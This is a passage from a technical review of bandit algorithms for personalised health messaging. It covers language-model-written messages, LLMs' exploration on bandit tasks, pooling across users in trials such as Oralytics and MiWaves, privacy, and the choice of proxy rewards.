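This model is called a restless bandit. Each arm has a state, here whether the mother is listening, which can change even when nobody phones her. In an ordinary bandit, an arm's state stays the same unless the algorithm chooses that arm. Suppose one mother will listen next week with probability 0.9 after a call and 0.85 without one, and another with probability 0.6 after a call and 0.3 without. A call adds 0.05 for the first mother and 0.3 for the second, so the workers should phone the second. A full calculation also counts later weeks. The standard method, which the mathematician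 Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, gives each person a score equal to the reward for not calling them that would make calling and not calling equally worthwhile. The workers then phone the people with the highest scores.

A restless bandit therefore rations a scarce service among many people, so calling one person means not calling another. The assistant has no such shortage, because it can offer a breathing exercise to every user at once.

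### A bandit picks the technique and a language model writes the message

Language models make it harder to decide what counts as an arm. An app that asks a model twice for a message about the benefits of walking will usually get two different texts. If each text were its own arm, the bandit would rarely try the same arm twice.

The simplest solution is to keep the technique as the arm and treat the wording as variation within it. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, call this design cMABxLLM, for a contextual multi-armed bandit combined with a large language model. Its daily routine has five steps:

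1. The user answers short questions, including how confident they feel about exercising, and writes a few sentences about their day.
2. The algorithm uses Thompson sampling. It draws one random value for each weight in its model and predicts the rating that each of the four techniques would get.
3. The technique with the highest prediction goes into the language model's prompt, which forbids switching to another.
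4. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a message from the technique, the user's answers and the user's own sentences.
5. The user rates the message from 1 to 5, and the algorithm updates its weights.

The formula for the predicted rating has a weakness. It is

predicted rating = (context × weights) + (a constant for the technique)

The weights on the context are the same for all four techniques, so a user's confidence that day raises or lowers all four predictions equally and can't change which one is highest. The algorithm, as Song and colleagues define it, can learn which technique is most popular overall but not which one suits a particular user or moment. To learn that, it would need separate weights for each technique and more data to estimate them.

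### The field study

Hofer, Song and their colleagues tested this design against four alternatives. They recruited through university departments and campus flyers, mostly in Toronto. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment, 28 completed the final questionnaire and 9 gave an interview. Their average age was 21.7. Each day for 28 days, the app picked one of the five ways of producing each participant's message, each with probability 0.2.

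The four techniques were self-monitoring (looking back on recent activity and noting the minutes), gain-framing (the benefits of exercise), loss-framing (the costs of inactivity) and social comparison (what others in the group are doing). Psychologists had written one fixed template for each. The participants gave 941 ratings, about 17 per active person.

| Way of producing the message | What picks the technique | Text | Ratings | Mean rating |
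|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Template | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Thompson sampling | Template | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model | The language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | The language model | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
| Bandit and language model (cMABxLLM) | Thompson sampling | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

Messages from the language model scored about one point higher than templates, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The three methods that used a language model did not differ clearly from one another, so the trial detected no gain from adding the bandit.

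The one-point gap has several possible causes, which the trial can't separate. The language model was given what the user wrote that day, and the templates didn't use it. One participant complained of writing a whole paragraph and getting back a request to enter the minutes walked. In the interviews, people wanted a reply in proportion to what they had shared, and some had shared a great deal, such as the death of a relative. A stock reply may annoy people much more after they have confided in an app than as an ordinary notification. Song and colleagues add that the language model's messages were longer than the templates, which may have raised the ratings regardless of content.

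#### Why the bandit added nothing

Judging by the published counts, the bandits seem to have learned little by the end. Participants rated 404 messages that used gain-framing, which turned out to be the best-rated technique. The language model used it in 60 to 70% of the messages for which it chose the technique itself, and random choice accounts for about 45 more. That leaves 89 to 127 of the 374 messages for which a bandit chose the technique, or 24 to 34%. A bandit that had learned nothing would have chosen gain-framing 25% of the time.

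The main cause is the small amount of data. Each of the two bandits learned only from its own ratings, pooled over all participants, with fewer than 50 per technique. Individual ratings varied so much that the estimated difference between two techniques had a typical error of about a quarter of a point. After adjusting for how the message was produced, gain-framing scored 0.23 above self-monitoring and loss-framing 0.30 below it, so these differences were about as large as the error.

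By those same estimates, always sending gain-framed messages would beat a random mix of the four techniques by about 0.3 points, so even a bandit that used the best technique from the start would have gained little. Replacing the template with the language model gained about three times as much. A bandit could do better by matching techniques to people, but the formula above does not allow that, and the researchers found no clear sign that the context changed which technique people preferred.

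The trial does not rule out a small benefit from the bandit. The mean ratings with and without it were both 3.79, and the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.2 points either way. Song and colleagues' regression puts the language model with the bandit 0.20 points ahead of the language model alone, also within the margin of error. But that estimate compares messages that use the same technique, and the bandit controls only the choice of technique, so the plain means are the better guide to what it contributed.

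#### One technique most of the time

Hofer and colleagues attribute the language model's heavy use of gain-framing to the lack of any instruction to vary its technique. When the model also received its earlier messages, it became more likely to repeat its early choices. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which gave the model a daily score for whether the user was more concerned with gains or with avoiding losses, and paired positive scores with gain-framing and negative scores with loss-framing. If most students scored above zero, the model may have been following instructions.

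Gain-framing got the best ratings, so the concentration did no visible harm over four weeks. Its raw average of 3.74, against 2.93 for loss-framing, overstates its lead because the language model wrote most of the gain-framed messages. But several interviewees valued the variety from the random design. One said that people choosing for themselves would probably stick to one type and never try the rest. A system that settles on one technique at the start would not detect that a user responds better to another.

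#### What a student sample and one rating allow

The rating was both the reward the bandits learned from and the trial's main outcome. This favours the bandits, because the researchers judged them on the same number they were designed to raise. A mismatch between the reward and the outcome therefore cannot explain why the bandits did not do better.

Relying on ratings weakens the result for the language model. A rating shows how a message comes across just after the user has read it, and a warm, detailed reply may please a person who then stays inactive. The papers report no step counts. The 28 people who filled in a motivation questionnaire before and after showed small and mixed changes, none of which remained statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Ratings also depend on how people think a message was produced. After the nine interviewees learned how the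 system had produced each of their messages, they ranked the language model's own choices lower and the bandit's templates higher.

The participants were young, mostly at university and paid for taking part, and the trial overlapped with final exams. The trial supports only the narrow conclusion that students who have just written about their day prefer a reply that responds to what they wrote. Larger trials that measure activity are needed to test whether such messages get people to exercise. *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study* (Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a large randomised trial of coaching by a language model. The student trial is also weak evidence against bandits in general, because the four techniques were similar, which left little to gain from choosing among them, and each bandit had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from.

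### Learning from the text itself

In the field study the wording mattered more than the technique, but cMABxLLM doesn't learn from it. If a gain-framed message gets 2 out of 5, the algorithm lowers its estimate for gain-framing, whether the text was warm or curt. Brooks and colleagues propose a generator-mediated bandit that keeps this information. Its arm is the prompt, and it models the prompt, the generated text and the user's response as separate steps.

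Suppose a prompt for an upbeat message usually produces one, but this time the language model writes a flat text and the user ignores it. An ordinary bandit lowers its estimate for the prompt, whereas a generator-mediated bandit records that a flat text failed. If anything, this raises its estimate for the prompt, because the prompt rarely produces flat texts.

The algorithm can't store whole texts as data points, so it reduces each one to a few scores, such as how optimistic or how formal it is. It then uses two models, one of the scores that each prompt tends to produce and one of how the user's response depends on the scores and the context. At each decision point it does the following:

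1. It draws one random version of each model from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling.
2. For each prompt, it averages the predicted response over all the texts the prompt could produce.
3. It sends the prompt with the highest average to the language model and delivers the resulting text to the user.
4. It scores the text, observes the response and updates both models.

For example, the draw might put the chance of a good response at 0.2 + 0.5 × optimism. If texts from the upbeat prompt have an average optimism of 0.8 and those from a matter-of-fact prompt 0.3, the predicted chances are 0.60 and 0.35, so the algorithm picks the upbeat prompt. Each response improves the estimate of optimism's effect, which applies to every prompt, including those the algorithm has never tried.

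Designers can build the model of what each prompt produces without any users, by running every prompt many times before the launch and scoring the results. In the simulations, about 50 texts for each combination of prompt and context gave most of the benefit.

#### When it should beat an ordinary bandit

Brooks and colleagues prove upper bounds on the regret of both approaches. Write T for the number of choices, K for the number of prompts, C for the number of different contexts and d for the number of scores per text. Let σ₁ be the variation in reward that comes from the changing texts, and σ₂ the remaining noise. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bounds are:

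- Ordinary Thompson sampling: (σ₁ + σ₂) × √(C × K × T)
- Generator-mediated, with the prompts tested in advance: σ₂ × d × √T

The second formula assumes that the response depends linearly on the scores and that the advance tests describe the texts accurately. It doesn't contain K, so adding prompts doesn't raise the bound. The generator-mediated bound is lower when d is less than (1 + σ₁/σ₂) × √(C × K). With 12 contexts, 5 prompts and equal amounts of both kinds of variation, that limit is about 15 scores. These are only upper bounds, so 15 is a rough guide. If the algorithm must learn what the prompts produce while it runs, its bound includes K again.

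#### The simulations

Brooks and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They based the users' behaviour on data from the 2023 Intern Health Study, which sent messages to medical interns. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000 texts in advance for each prompt and context, and the simulation drew from these. The reward was the square root of the next day's step count. Each result is an average over 250 runs.

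When the simulated reward depended only on how optimistic the text was, the generator-mediated methods had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, and the version with advance testing did best. Its regret stayed about the same as the number of prompts grew to 40. The version that learned what the prompts produce as it went fell behind a simple Thompson sampler that ignored context. A variant that replaced the linear formula with neural networks gave erratic results.

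The method depends heavily on choosing the right scores. When users responded to optimism but the algorithm tracked another quality, it still did well if the two qualities were closely related, like optimism and encouragement. If they were only weakly related, like optimism and formality, it could do worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. This is a serious limitation for an app, because nobody knows in advance which qualities of a message make a given person go for a walk.

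The simulations are also easier than real use would be. The simulated users responded to the same scores that the algorithm could see, and the main experiments had less noise than the real data. When the researchers raised the noise towards the real level, all the methods got worse and the differences between them shrank. In one experiment with heavy noise and 40 prompts, regret was still climbing steadily after 10,000 choices, which would take one user 27 years at one message a day. The theory is a good account of how to learn from generated text, but an app would need either a much less noisy reward than daily steps or data from many users.

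A more cautious design uses a language model to help choose messages rather than write them. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, a 2025 study, pairs a Thompson sampler with a language model that acts as a judge. The model reads the user's own description of their state, which the sampler can't use, and helps match the message to it. The designers still write every message, so the arms stay fixed and users receive only text that a person has checked. So far the researchers have tested the design only in a simulation of physical activity, where it did better than the sampler alone.

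### Can a language model do the exploring itself?

In two conditions of the field study, the language model chose the technique without a bandit. Researchers have tested this ability directly by giving language models ordinary bandit problems. The researchers describe the arms in the prompt, list the results so far and ask for the next choice.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The main problem had five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it in more than 60% of runs of 500 choices. A greedy algorithm fails in the same way. In other set-ups the models kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with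 a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average reward, which a bandit algorithm would normally compute itself.

Newer models have overcome some of these problems. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploitation separately by asking models to name the arm with the best record. GPT-5-mini was right every time with five arms, even from an unsorted list of results. Adding context made the task much harder. When the contexts and choices were everyday situations described in words, a simple linear regression found the best arm about 70% of the time, even though the rewards were not linear, and GPT-5.2 did clearly worse. An assistant's task also has contexts, so it resembles this harder test more than the buttons.

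Exploration has improved less. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), models that reason before answering explored as purposefully as people did when the arms' rewards stayed fixed, but not when the rewards drifted, as a user's response to an offer is likely to do. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit rules beat language models on every task in its collection. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had to learn which of several other agents to delegate work to, and often committed to one after a few noisy results. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models tested but still far less than an upper-confidence-bound algorithm.

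The most relevant result for a health assistant concerns the names of the arms. A bandit algorithm treats an arm as a number, but a language model's choice can also depend on the arm's name. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on problems with three arms and no noise, so trying each arm once reveals the best, and changed only the labels. In one task, the prompt described a user's tastes and climate, and the model recommended clothes. The labels were random characters, garments whose rewards matched common sense, or the same garments with the best and worst rewards swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 (always the best arm) to 1 (always the worst).

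| Player | Random labels | Sensible labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With sensible labels, all three models beat UCB1 because they could guess the answer. When the labels were misleading, the models often stuck to their guess and did far worse than UCB1, which ignores the labels. Gemini was the exception in most of the other tasks, exploring quickly whatever the labels. Warning the models in the prompt that names might mislead usually helped when the names were misleading, though the size of the effect varied widely, and the warning tended to raise regret when the names were accurate. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps are very large.

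An assistant's arms have meaningful names, such as "breathing exercise" or "the benefits of walking", so a language model starts with a sensible guess about which one people like. That guess may be good for an average user, which is an advantage in the first week, when a bandit has no data. For a user who differs from the average, the guess could keep the model from trying the option that works. The concentration on gain-framing in the field study fits this pattern, although the study can't show that the names caused it.

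Some of these findings will soon be out of date. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5-mini, models went from often failing to pick the best record to never failing, and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite already have successors. But developers have little reason to wait for a language model that explores well on its own, because Thompson sampling takes a few lines of code, uses almost no computing power and gives a known probability for every choice, which methods such as action-centring need.

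Language models are more useful for drawing up the list of arms. Harris and Slivkins had them propose a small set of candidates from a very large space, such as films for a viewer or titles for a scientific abstract. An ordinary bandit algorithm could then learn which candidate was best. The models' candidates were much better than those from simple methods, such as picking films by genre. In an assistant, a language model could propose 50 messages for a new user, a clinician could approve five, and the bandit could try each one 12 times in 60 days.

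## What the algorithm knows about the user, and what it borrows from others

Even with a good list of arms, the algorithm must still choose the right one for each occasion. A reminder to brush helps a user who would have forgotten, but may irritate one who was about to brush anyway. The algorithm can distinguish these occasions only if the context records the difference, so designers have to choose what to record. They must also decide how much the algorithm may rely on other people's responses while it has little data on a new user.

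### What goes into the context

Three apps show what information these algorithms usually use. HeartSteps is the walking app from the earlier sections. Oralytics prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, and MiWaves sends messages to people aged 18 to 25 who want to use less cannabis. In all three, the algorithm decides only whether to send a message.

| Information | HeartSteps | Oralytics | MiWaves |
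|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not used | Morning or evening | Morning or evening |
| Place | Home or work, or elsewhere; temperature there | Not used | Not used |
| Recent behaviour | Steps in the past half hour and the day before; variation in steps over the past week | Average brushing over the past week | See survey answers |
| Recent messages | Recent dose of suggestions | Share of prompts sent over the past week | Not used |
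| App use | Screens viewed in a day | Whether the user opened the app the day before | Recent engagement, high or low |
| Survey answers | Not used | Not used | Cannabis use, yes or no |

The MiWaves algorithm fills in missing values crudely. It counts a missed check-in as cannabis use, because its designers expected to recruit regular users (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *reBandit*). In the spring 2024 pilot, the 122 participants completed about 77% of their check-ins (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025, *It felt more real*), so up to a quarter of the values for cannabis use may be guesses.

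Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) stress in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* that a feature is useful only if it reaches the algorithm in time. Oralytics builds each day's context at about four in the morning, before the previous evening's brushing window has closed, so the morning's choice usually doesn't take that evening's brushing into account. Its decision points also depend on the brushing times that participants gave at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) reports that these times never changed during the trial, even if a participant's routine did.

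Asking the user is more flexible than sensing, but it can change the behavior being measured. In the MiWaves exit survey, 23 people praised the check-ins for making them think about their habits, and one said that having to report cannabis use had led them to cut down. Everyone received the check-ins regardless of what the algorithm chose, so the algorithm could not learn whether they helped.

### Predicting the user and predicting the benefit

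A feature can predict how the user will do without predicting whether the intervention will help. The made-up figures below give average seconds of brushing.

| Situation | Without a prompt | With a prompt | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Evening | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Opened the app yesterday | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| Did not open the app yesterday | 50 | 50 | 0 |

People brush for 20 seconds longer in the evening, but prompts are no more effective then, so the time of day should not affect the choice to send one. Recent app use should affect it, because prompts work only on people who opened the app the day before. An algorithm that sent prompts whenever it expected the most brushing would favour evenings for no reason.

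For this reason, the HeartSteps formula has separate lists of features for the baseline and the benefit. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot in which only four of the seven features can change the choice in a given situation. Temperature and earlier step counts just make the estimates less noisy. The exercise-message trial in the previous section had all its context in the baseline, so its bandit could not match techniques to people.

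### What an extra feature costs

Each feature added to the model of a prompt's benefit gives the algorithm another weight to estimate from the same data. In Oralytics, a participant's brushing time typically varied by about 62 seconds around that person's own average. The next table shows the typical error in the estimated benefit of a prompt if the algorithm estimates that benefit separately for each combination of features. The errors are calculated assuming the 62-second variation, 140 decision points per person, prompts at half of them, and yes-or-no features that split the decision points evenly.

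| Features | Situations | Decision points in each, per user | Error, one user | Error, 72 users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 140 | 10 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 2 | 70 | 15 s | 1.7 s |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 21 s | 2.5 s |
| 3 | 8 | 17.5 | 30 s | 3.5 s |

One user's data cannot reliably reveal a ten-second benefit from a prompt, even without any features. Three features triple the error, because the algorithm then has eight separate benefits to learn. A linear formula reduces these to four weights by assuming that the effects of features add up. Extra features still make learning harder, and the upper bound on regret that Tomkins and colleagues prove grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

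Adding features also makes false patterns more likely. For one HeartSteps user, suggestions seemed to help when their step count at that hour had been steady but not when it had varied. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the algorithm's random choices can produce such a pattern by chance.

An algorithm can learn whether a fixed trait matters only by comparing users. A 30-day trial of *Drink Less*, an app for people who drink at risky levels, had 349 participants, and *BFTS* (2026) uses its data to test bandits whose context includes age and a score from an alcohol questionnaire. The trial has 10,470 decision points in total, but each person's score is the same at all 30 of their decision points, so the sample for learning whether the score matters is 349 people.

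### The cold start

At the first decision point the algorithm has no data on the user, which is known as the cold-start problem. A good prior partly solves it. Švihrová and colleagues advise starting from a neutral prior only if no earlier data exist. The Oralytics team worked with dental experts to build a prior from a nine-person pilot. That prior put the benefit of a prompt at 53 seconds for someone who had opened the app the day before and at zero for everyone else. The 53-second estimate had a standard deviation of 56 seconds, so new data could easily overturn it.

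The rest of the answer depends on whose data update the prior. There are three common models:

- One model per user: each user has separate weights, and the algorithm updates them from that user's data alone.
- One model for all (full pooling): everyone shares a single set of weights, and every user's data update it.
- Partial pooling: each user's weights are the group's weights plus a personal deviation, which statisticians call a random effect.

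The second HeartSteps trial mostly used one model per user. *Counterfactual inference in sequential experiments* (2022) analyses 45 of its participants, 35 of whom had a model of their own. No participant had more than 164 usable decision points out of a possible 450 over 90 days, because the app sent nothing to people who were already active, had just received a notification or had lost their connection. Separate models suit people who respond very differently from one another, but a person may finish the programme before their model has learned much.

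### One model for everyone in Oralytics

Full pooling is the opposite choice, and Oralytics is its best-documented example. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each received an electric toothbrush that recorded brushing. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt in the hour before their usual brushing time.

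The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a single linear model, which it updated every Sunday with all users' data. The main outcome is seconds of brushing, minus any time spent pressing too hard, up to 180. The reward also subtracts a penalty for prompts that may wear the user out.

With one shared model, a participant's probability of getting a prompt depends on their context, such as recent brushing and app use. Two participants with the same context get the same probability, even if they have responded differently to prompts in the past.

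The team expected participants to differ but pooled their data anyway because it was so noisy. Participants did not brush at all in 48% of the decision windows and brushed for an average of 131 seconds in the others, so a single result is weak evidence of how well the prompt before it worked. After the trial, the team checked the decision to pool by fitting a model to each of the 72 participants with usable data. They then simulated the whole trial 500 times with a shared model and 500 times with one model per participant.

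| | Full pooling | No pooling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brushing | 69.72 s | 69.38 s | 0.35 s |
| Brushing at the 25th percentile of participants | 43.05 s | 43.02 s | 0.03 s |

The difference in the averages is about five times its simulation error, so random variation between reruns does not explain it. But the difference is only a third of a second, or half of one per cent of the average, which adds up to 49 seconds of brushing over all 140 decision points in ten weeks. The two methods are indistinguishable at the 25th percentile.

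Trella and colleagues' result supports the claim that pooling did no harm on average, which is more modest than their conclusion that it was worth it. Even the modest claim depends on how they built the simulation. Their models do not allow a prompt to reduce anyone's brushing, because the team considered such an effect nonsensical. The simulation therefore excludes users who brush less because prompts annoy them, and these users have the most to lose from a shared model. The error margins also cover only random variation between reruns, not the uncertainty in the 72 individual models, each of which the team fitted to one person's noisy data.

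### How partial pooling weighs one user against the group

Partial pooling avoids the choice between these extremes. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single weight, the benefit of a prompt. Suppose the algorithm knows from many other users that a prompt adds 10 seconds on average. One user's record shows the opposite, with 10 seconds less brushing after prompts than without them. The estimate for this user is a weighted average of the two figures, and the user's own record gets the share

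s² / (s² + e²)

s is the standard deviation of the true benefit across users, and e is the typical error of this user's own estimate. With the noise level from Oralytics and prompts sent half the time, e is 33 seconds after one week. If s is 10 seconds, the share of the user's own record is 100 / (100 + 1,098), or 8.3%. The combined estimate is then 8.3% of −10 plus 91.7% of 10, which is 8.3 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other values, with the share in brackets.

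| Time in the trial | Users differ little (s = 3) | Users differ moderately (s = 10) | Users differ a lot (s = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9.8 s (1%) | 8.3 s (8%) | 1.0 s (45%) |
| 5 weeks | 9.2 s (4%) | 3.7 s (31%) | −6.1 s (80%) |
| 10 weeks | 8.5 s (8%) | 0.5 s (48%) | −7.8 s (89%) |

The algorithm should discount a user's early record because a user who gains 10 seconds from prompts would still show a loss of 10 seconds or more 27% of the time after one week, but only 3% of the time after ten. For the user in the middle column, plain Thompson sampling would send a prompt with probability 81% after one week, 67% after five and 53% after ten. After ten weeks, a model of this user alone, with a neutral prior, would send a prompt with probability 17%. A fully pooled model would still estimate a gain of 10 seconds and send a prompt almost every time.

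So the result depends heavily on s, which nobody knows in advance. The algorithm estimates s by empirical Bayes, choosing the value that makes the rewards observed so far most likely. If users' records differ no more than noise alone would explain, the estimate of s shrinks and the algorithm pools their data more.

### Partial pooling in HeartSteps and MiWaves

Tomkins and colleagues tried partial pooling on ten participants in the second HeartSteps trial. The algorithm learned from those ten and from the ten who had enrolled before them, so it had 107 usable data points on the day the first pooled user joined. One participant supplied about that many in 90 days, since only about 23% of decision points were usable. To keep the model simple, the team let only two weights vary between people, one for general activity and one for the general benefit of a suggestion. The algorithm could learn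 that a user responded less than others overall, but not that this user responded differently at home.

When the team fitted all three models to the pilot's data, the separate models barely moved from their priors. The partly pooled estimates differed between people and were much less uncertain than the separate ones. The pilot had ten participants and no comparison group, so it shows that the method can run in a live trial but provides little evidence about whether it helps.

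reBandit, which Ghosh and colleagues built for MiWaves, gives every weight a personal deviation. With only 30 days and 60 decision points per person, they ruled out separate models from the start. To test the design, they simulated 500 trials of 120 users, based on 42 participants in an earlier study. The reward at each decision point ran from 0 to 3 according to the user's engagement, so the maximum total was 180. These are the average totals when messages do not wear users out:

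| Simulated effect of messages | Partial pooling (reBandit) | One model for all | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 128.54 | 127.78 | 127.83 |
| Low | 129.44 | 129.10 | 128.97 |
| High | 132.25 | 132.21 | 131.05 |

The margin of error is just under 0.2 on each figure. Where messages have little effect, partial pooling does 0.6% better, and full pooling does no better than choosing by coin toss. Where messages work well, the two kinds of pooling tie. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the tie to their simulator. They made messages more effective by giving every simulated user a benefit, which also made the users more alike. The real trial had no group with a fully pooled model, so it cannot show which kind of pooling would have worked better with real people.

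### Who pays for pooling

Full pooling gives a user the intervention that suits most people in the same context. Tomkins and colleagues simulated the worst case, a population of two hidden types. A suggestion to be active was the best choice in 75% of situations for one type and in 25% for the other. The fully pooled algorithm sent the first type that suggestion 49% of the time and the second type 46% of the time, both close to the average of the two ideal rates. But when all simulated users responded alike, full pooling did best.

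In the pilot, the partly pooled model showed little evidence that suggestions helped one participant, who rarely used the app and whose activity had varied little that week. Tomkins and colleagues think a single shared model might have sent this person too many suggestions.

People can respond differently in the same recorded context because the phone doesn't record much of their lives, such as whether they are caring for a relative. If an unrecorded circumstance is common in the whole population but rare among the participants, the shared weights will mostly reflect people without it. Trella and colleagues recommend checking an algorithm's results for the worst-off quarter of users as well as the average. This check is sensible, but it can miss people who are harmed by pooling. A participant who brushes well and dislikes prompts may brush for several seconds less because of a shared model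 and still be far above the bottom quarter.

Pooling also favours users who join late. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the algorithm used only its prior to choose until the first Sunday after the fifteenth participant had started, which they expected to take about five weeks. The first participants would spend about half of their 70 days supplying data that mainly helped others. Partial pooling has the same problem, since the first users have no one else's data to draw on.

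### Location, mood and other private data

Some of the most promising features are also the most private. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) lists GPS position and self-reported mood, stress and cravings among the inputs that such systems collect. Of the 112 people who completed the MiWaves exit survey, 102 were comfortable answering its personal questions. They had volunteered for a cannabis study and stayed to the end, so they were probably more comfortable than the general public would be.

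The context can contain far less than the phone collects. HeartSteps reduces the user's location to one value, home or work versus elsewhere, but the phone still has to determine the location, and the app also uses it to look up the temperature. MiWaves asks about stress, sleep, exercise and cannabis, but its algorithm uses only the answer about cannabis. Designers also have a statistical reason to leave out a sensitive feature that does not change the benefit of an intervention, because it cannot improve the choice.

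HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves all ran most of the algorithm in the cloud, which made it easier to log every decision and check it afterwards. Running the algorithm on the user's phone keeps the data on the device, but the phone may lack the storage for complete logs, and researchers may then be unable to reconstruct why the algorithm sent a message.

Pooling makes it harder to keep everything on the phone, because the shared weights depend on data from everyone. But the reBandit formulas use each user's history only through running sums, such as the products of features and rewards added up over all decision points, so a phone could compute these sums and send only them, not the raw diary. The sums are still personal data. For a yes-or-no feature, one of them is the number of decision points at which the answer was yes, so the server would still learn how often a user reported cannabis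 use.

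## What counts as reward

Designers also have to decide what the reward measures. The distal outcome, such as less depression after two months, comes too late and only once per user. If the assistant chooses five times a day, it has made 300 choices by then, and a single score can't show which of them helped. Scores from other users don't solve this, because each results from a different mixture of exercises, walks and no offers, and arrives only after that user has finished. In a randomised trial, the scores could show whether the programme works as a whole, but they can't guide the assistant's individual choices.

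Designers therefore reward something they can measure sooner, called a proxy. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the proxy in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The distal outcome is the amount of sodium in the person's diet. The proximal outcome is whether the person makes a low-salt choice on a given visit to a shop or restaurant. The phone cannot detect that choice, so the reward is whether the person opens the app.

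For a bandit's reward to lead to a better distal outcome, it has to track the proximal outcome, so that notifications that get people to open the app also get them to choose less salt. The proximal outcome then has to cause the distal one, not just correlate with it. Active people may be less depressed because depression keeps people indoors, in which case an extra walk after a phone message might do nothing for mood. The intervention also must not harm the distal outcome in another way. A message that gets someone walking but makes them feel watched could raise their step count and worsen their depression.

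The reward only has to rank the arms, including sending nothing, correctly for this user at this moment, even if it doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

### Four kinds of reward

**Sensor readings.** PEARL was a 60-day trial of exercise messages with 13,463 Fitbit users. Its algorithm chose one of six message themes and a morning or afternoon delivery each day. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

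reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the message − baseline) / baseline

The baseline is the user's average from the month before the trial, calculated separately for morning and afternoon messages and for weekdays and weekends. Suppose a user's baseline is 5,600 steps for a weekday morning and 7,000 for a weekend morning. If the user takes 6,160 steps after a Tuesday morning message, the reward is 560 / 5,600 = 0.10. If the user takes 6,160 steps after a Sunday morning message, the reward is −840 / 7,000 = −0.12.

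Dividing by the baseline makes users comparable, but it also gives less active users more weight. An extra 500 steps earn a reward of 0.25 for someone who averages 2,000 and 0.07 for someone who averages 7,000. PEARL pooled everyone's data, so the least active users, and their ordinary day-to-day variation, had the most influence on what the algorithm learned. The baseline also goes out of date. People in the trial's comparison group, who got no messages, took about 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial, so the average reward could have been about 0.07 even if the messages had no effect. An outdated baseline doesn't bias the choice among messages sent in the same week, but it does make the average reward a poor measure of the messages' effect.

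In *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025), the reward was a student's stated willingness to follow a suggestion. The study gave 70 students in India an app called LogMe for two weeks, which sent a notification every hour during the day. A student who tapped it reported what they were doing and whether they were alone, then saw a suggestion, such as neck rolls or calling a loved one, and was asked whether they would do it now. "Yes" counted as a reward of 1, "yes, but not feasible right now" as 0.5, and "no" as 0.

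The researchers told the students that they didn't have to do the tasks, so the reward measures only what people said they were willing to do. Because a suggestion that a student likes but can't do at the time earns 0.5, the algorithm treats one that everybody likes and nobody can do as equal to one that half the students accept and half refuse, although nobody does the first and up to half may do the second. For the same reason, the study's finding that the average reward exceeded 0.5 in every situation is weak evidence that the algorithm was learning.

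**App use.** In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a grocery shop or restaurant, and 0 otherwise. The phone detects arrivals from its location. Gonzalez and colleagues considered asking people what they had bought, but decided that the questions would be a burden, that many would go unanswered and that the answers might not match what people did. Laboratory tests of sodium cannot measure the effect of a single shopping trip.

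**Self-report.** Users can rate the message, as in the exercise-message trial or with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in PEARL, or they can report on themselves. A report of mood, such as whether the user feels calmer after half an hour, is closer to the outcome that matters, but it also depends on everything else that happened in that half hour.

### Testing the rewards on difficult users

The table shows roughly how each reward would score three users who are easy to misjudge.

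| Reward | Now has the habit and needs no help | Too distressed to look at the phone | Enjoys the message and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps against baseline | High after every message | Low, if the user is wearing the tracker | About 0 |
| Stated willingness | Depends on the question | Missing | 1 |
| Opening the app | 0 | 0 | 1, if the user opens it |
| Rating of the message | Unpredictable | Missing | High |

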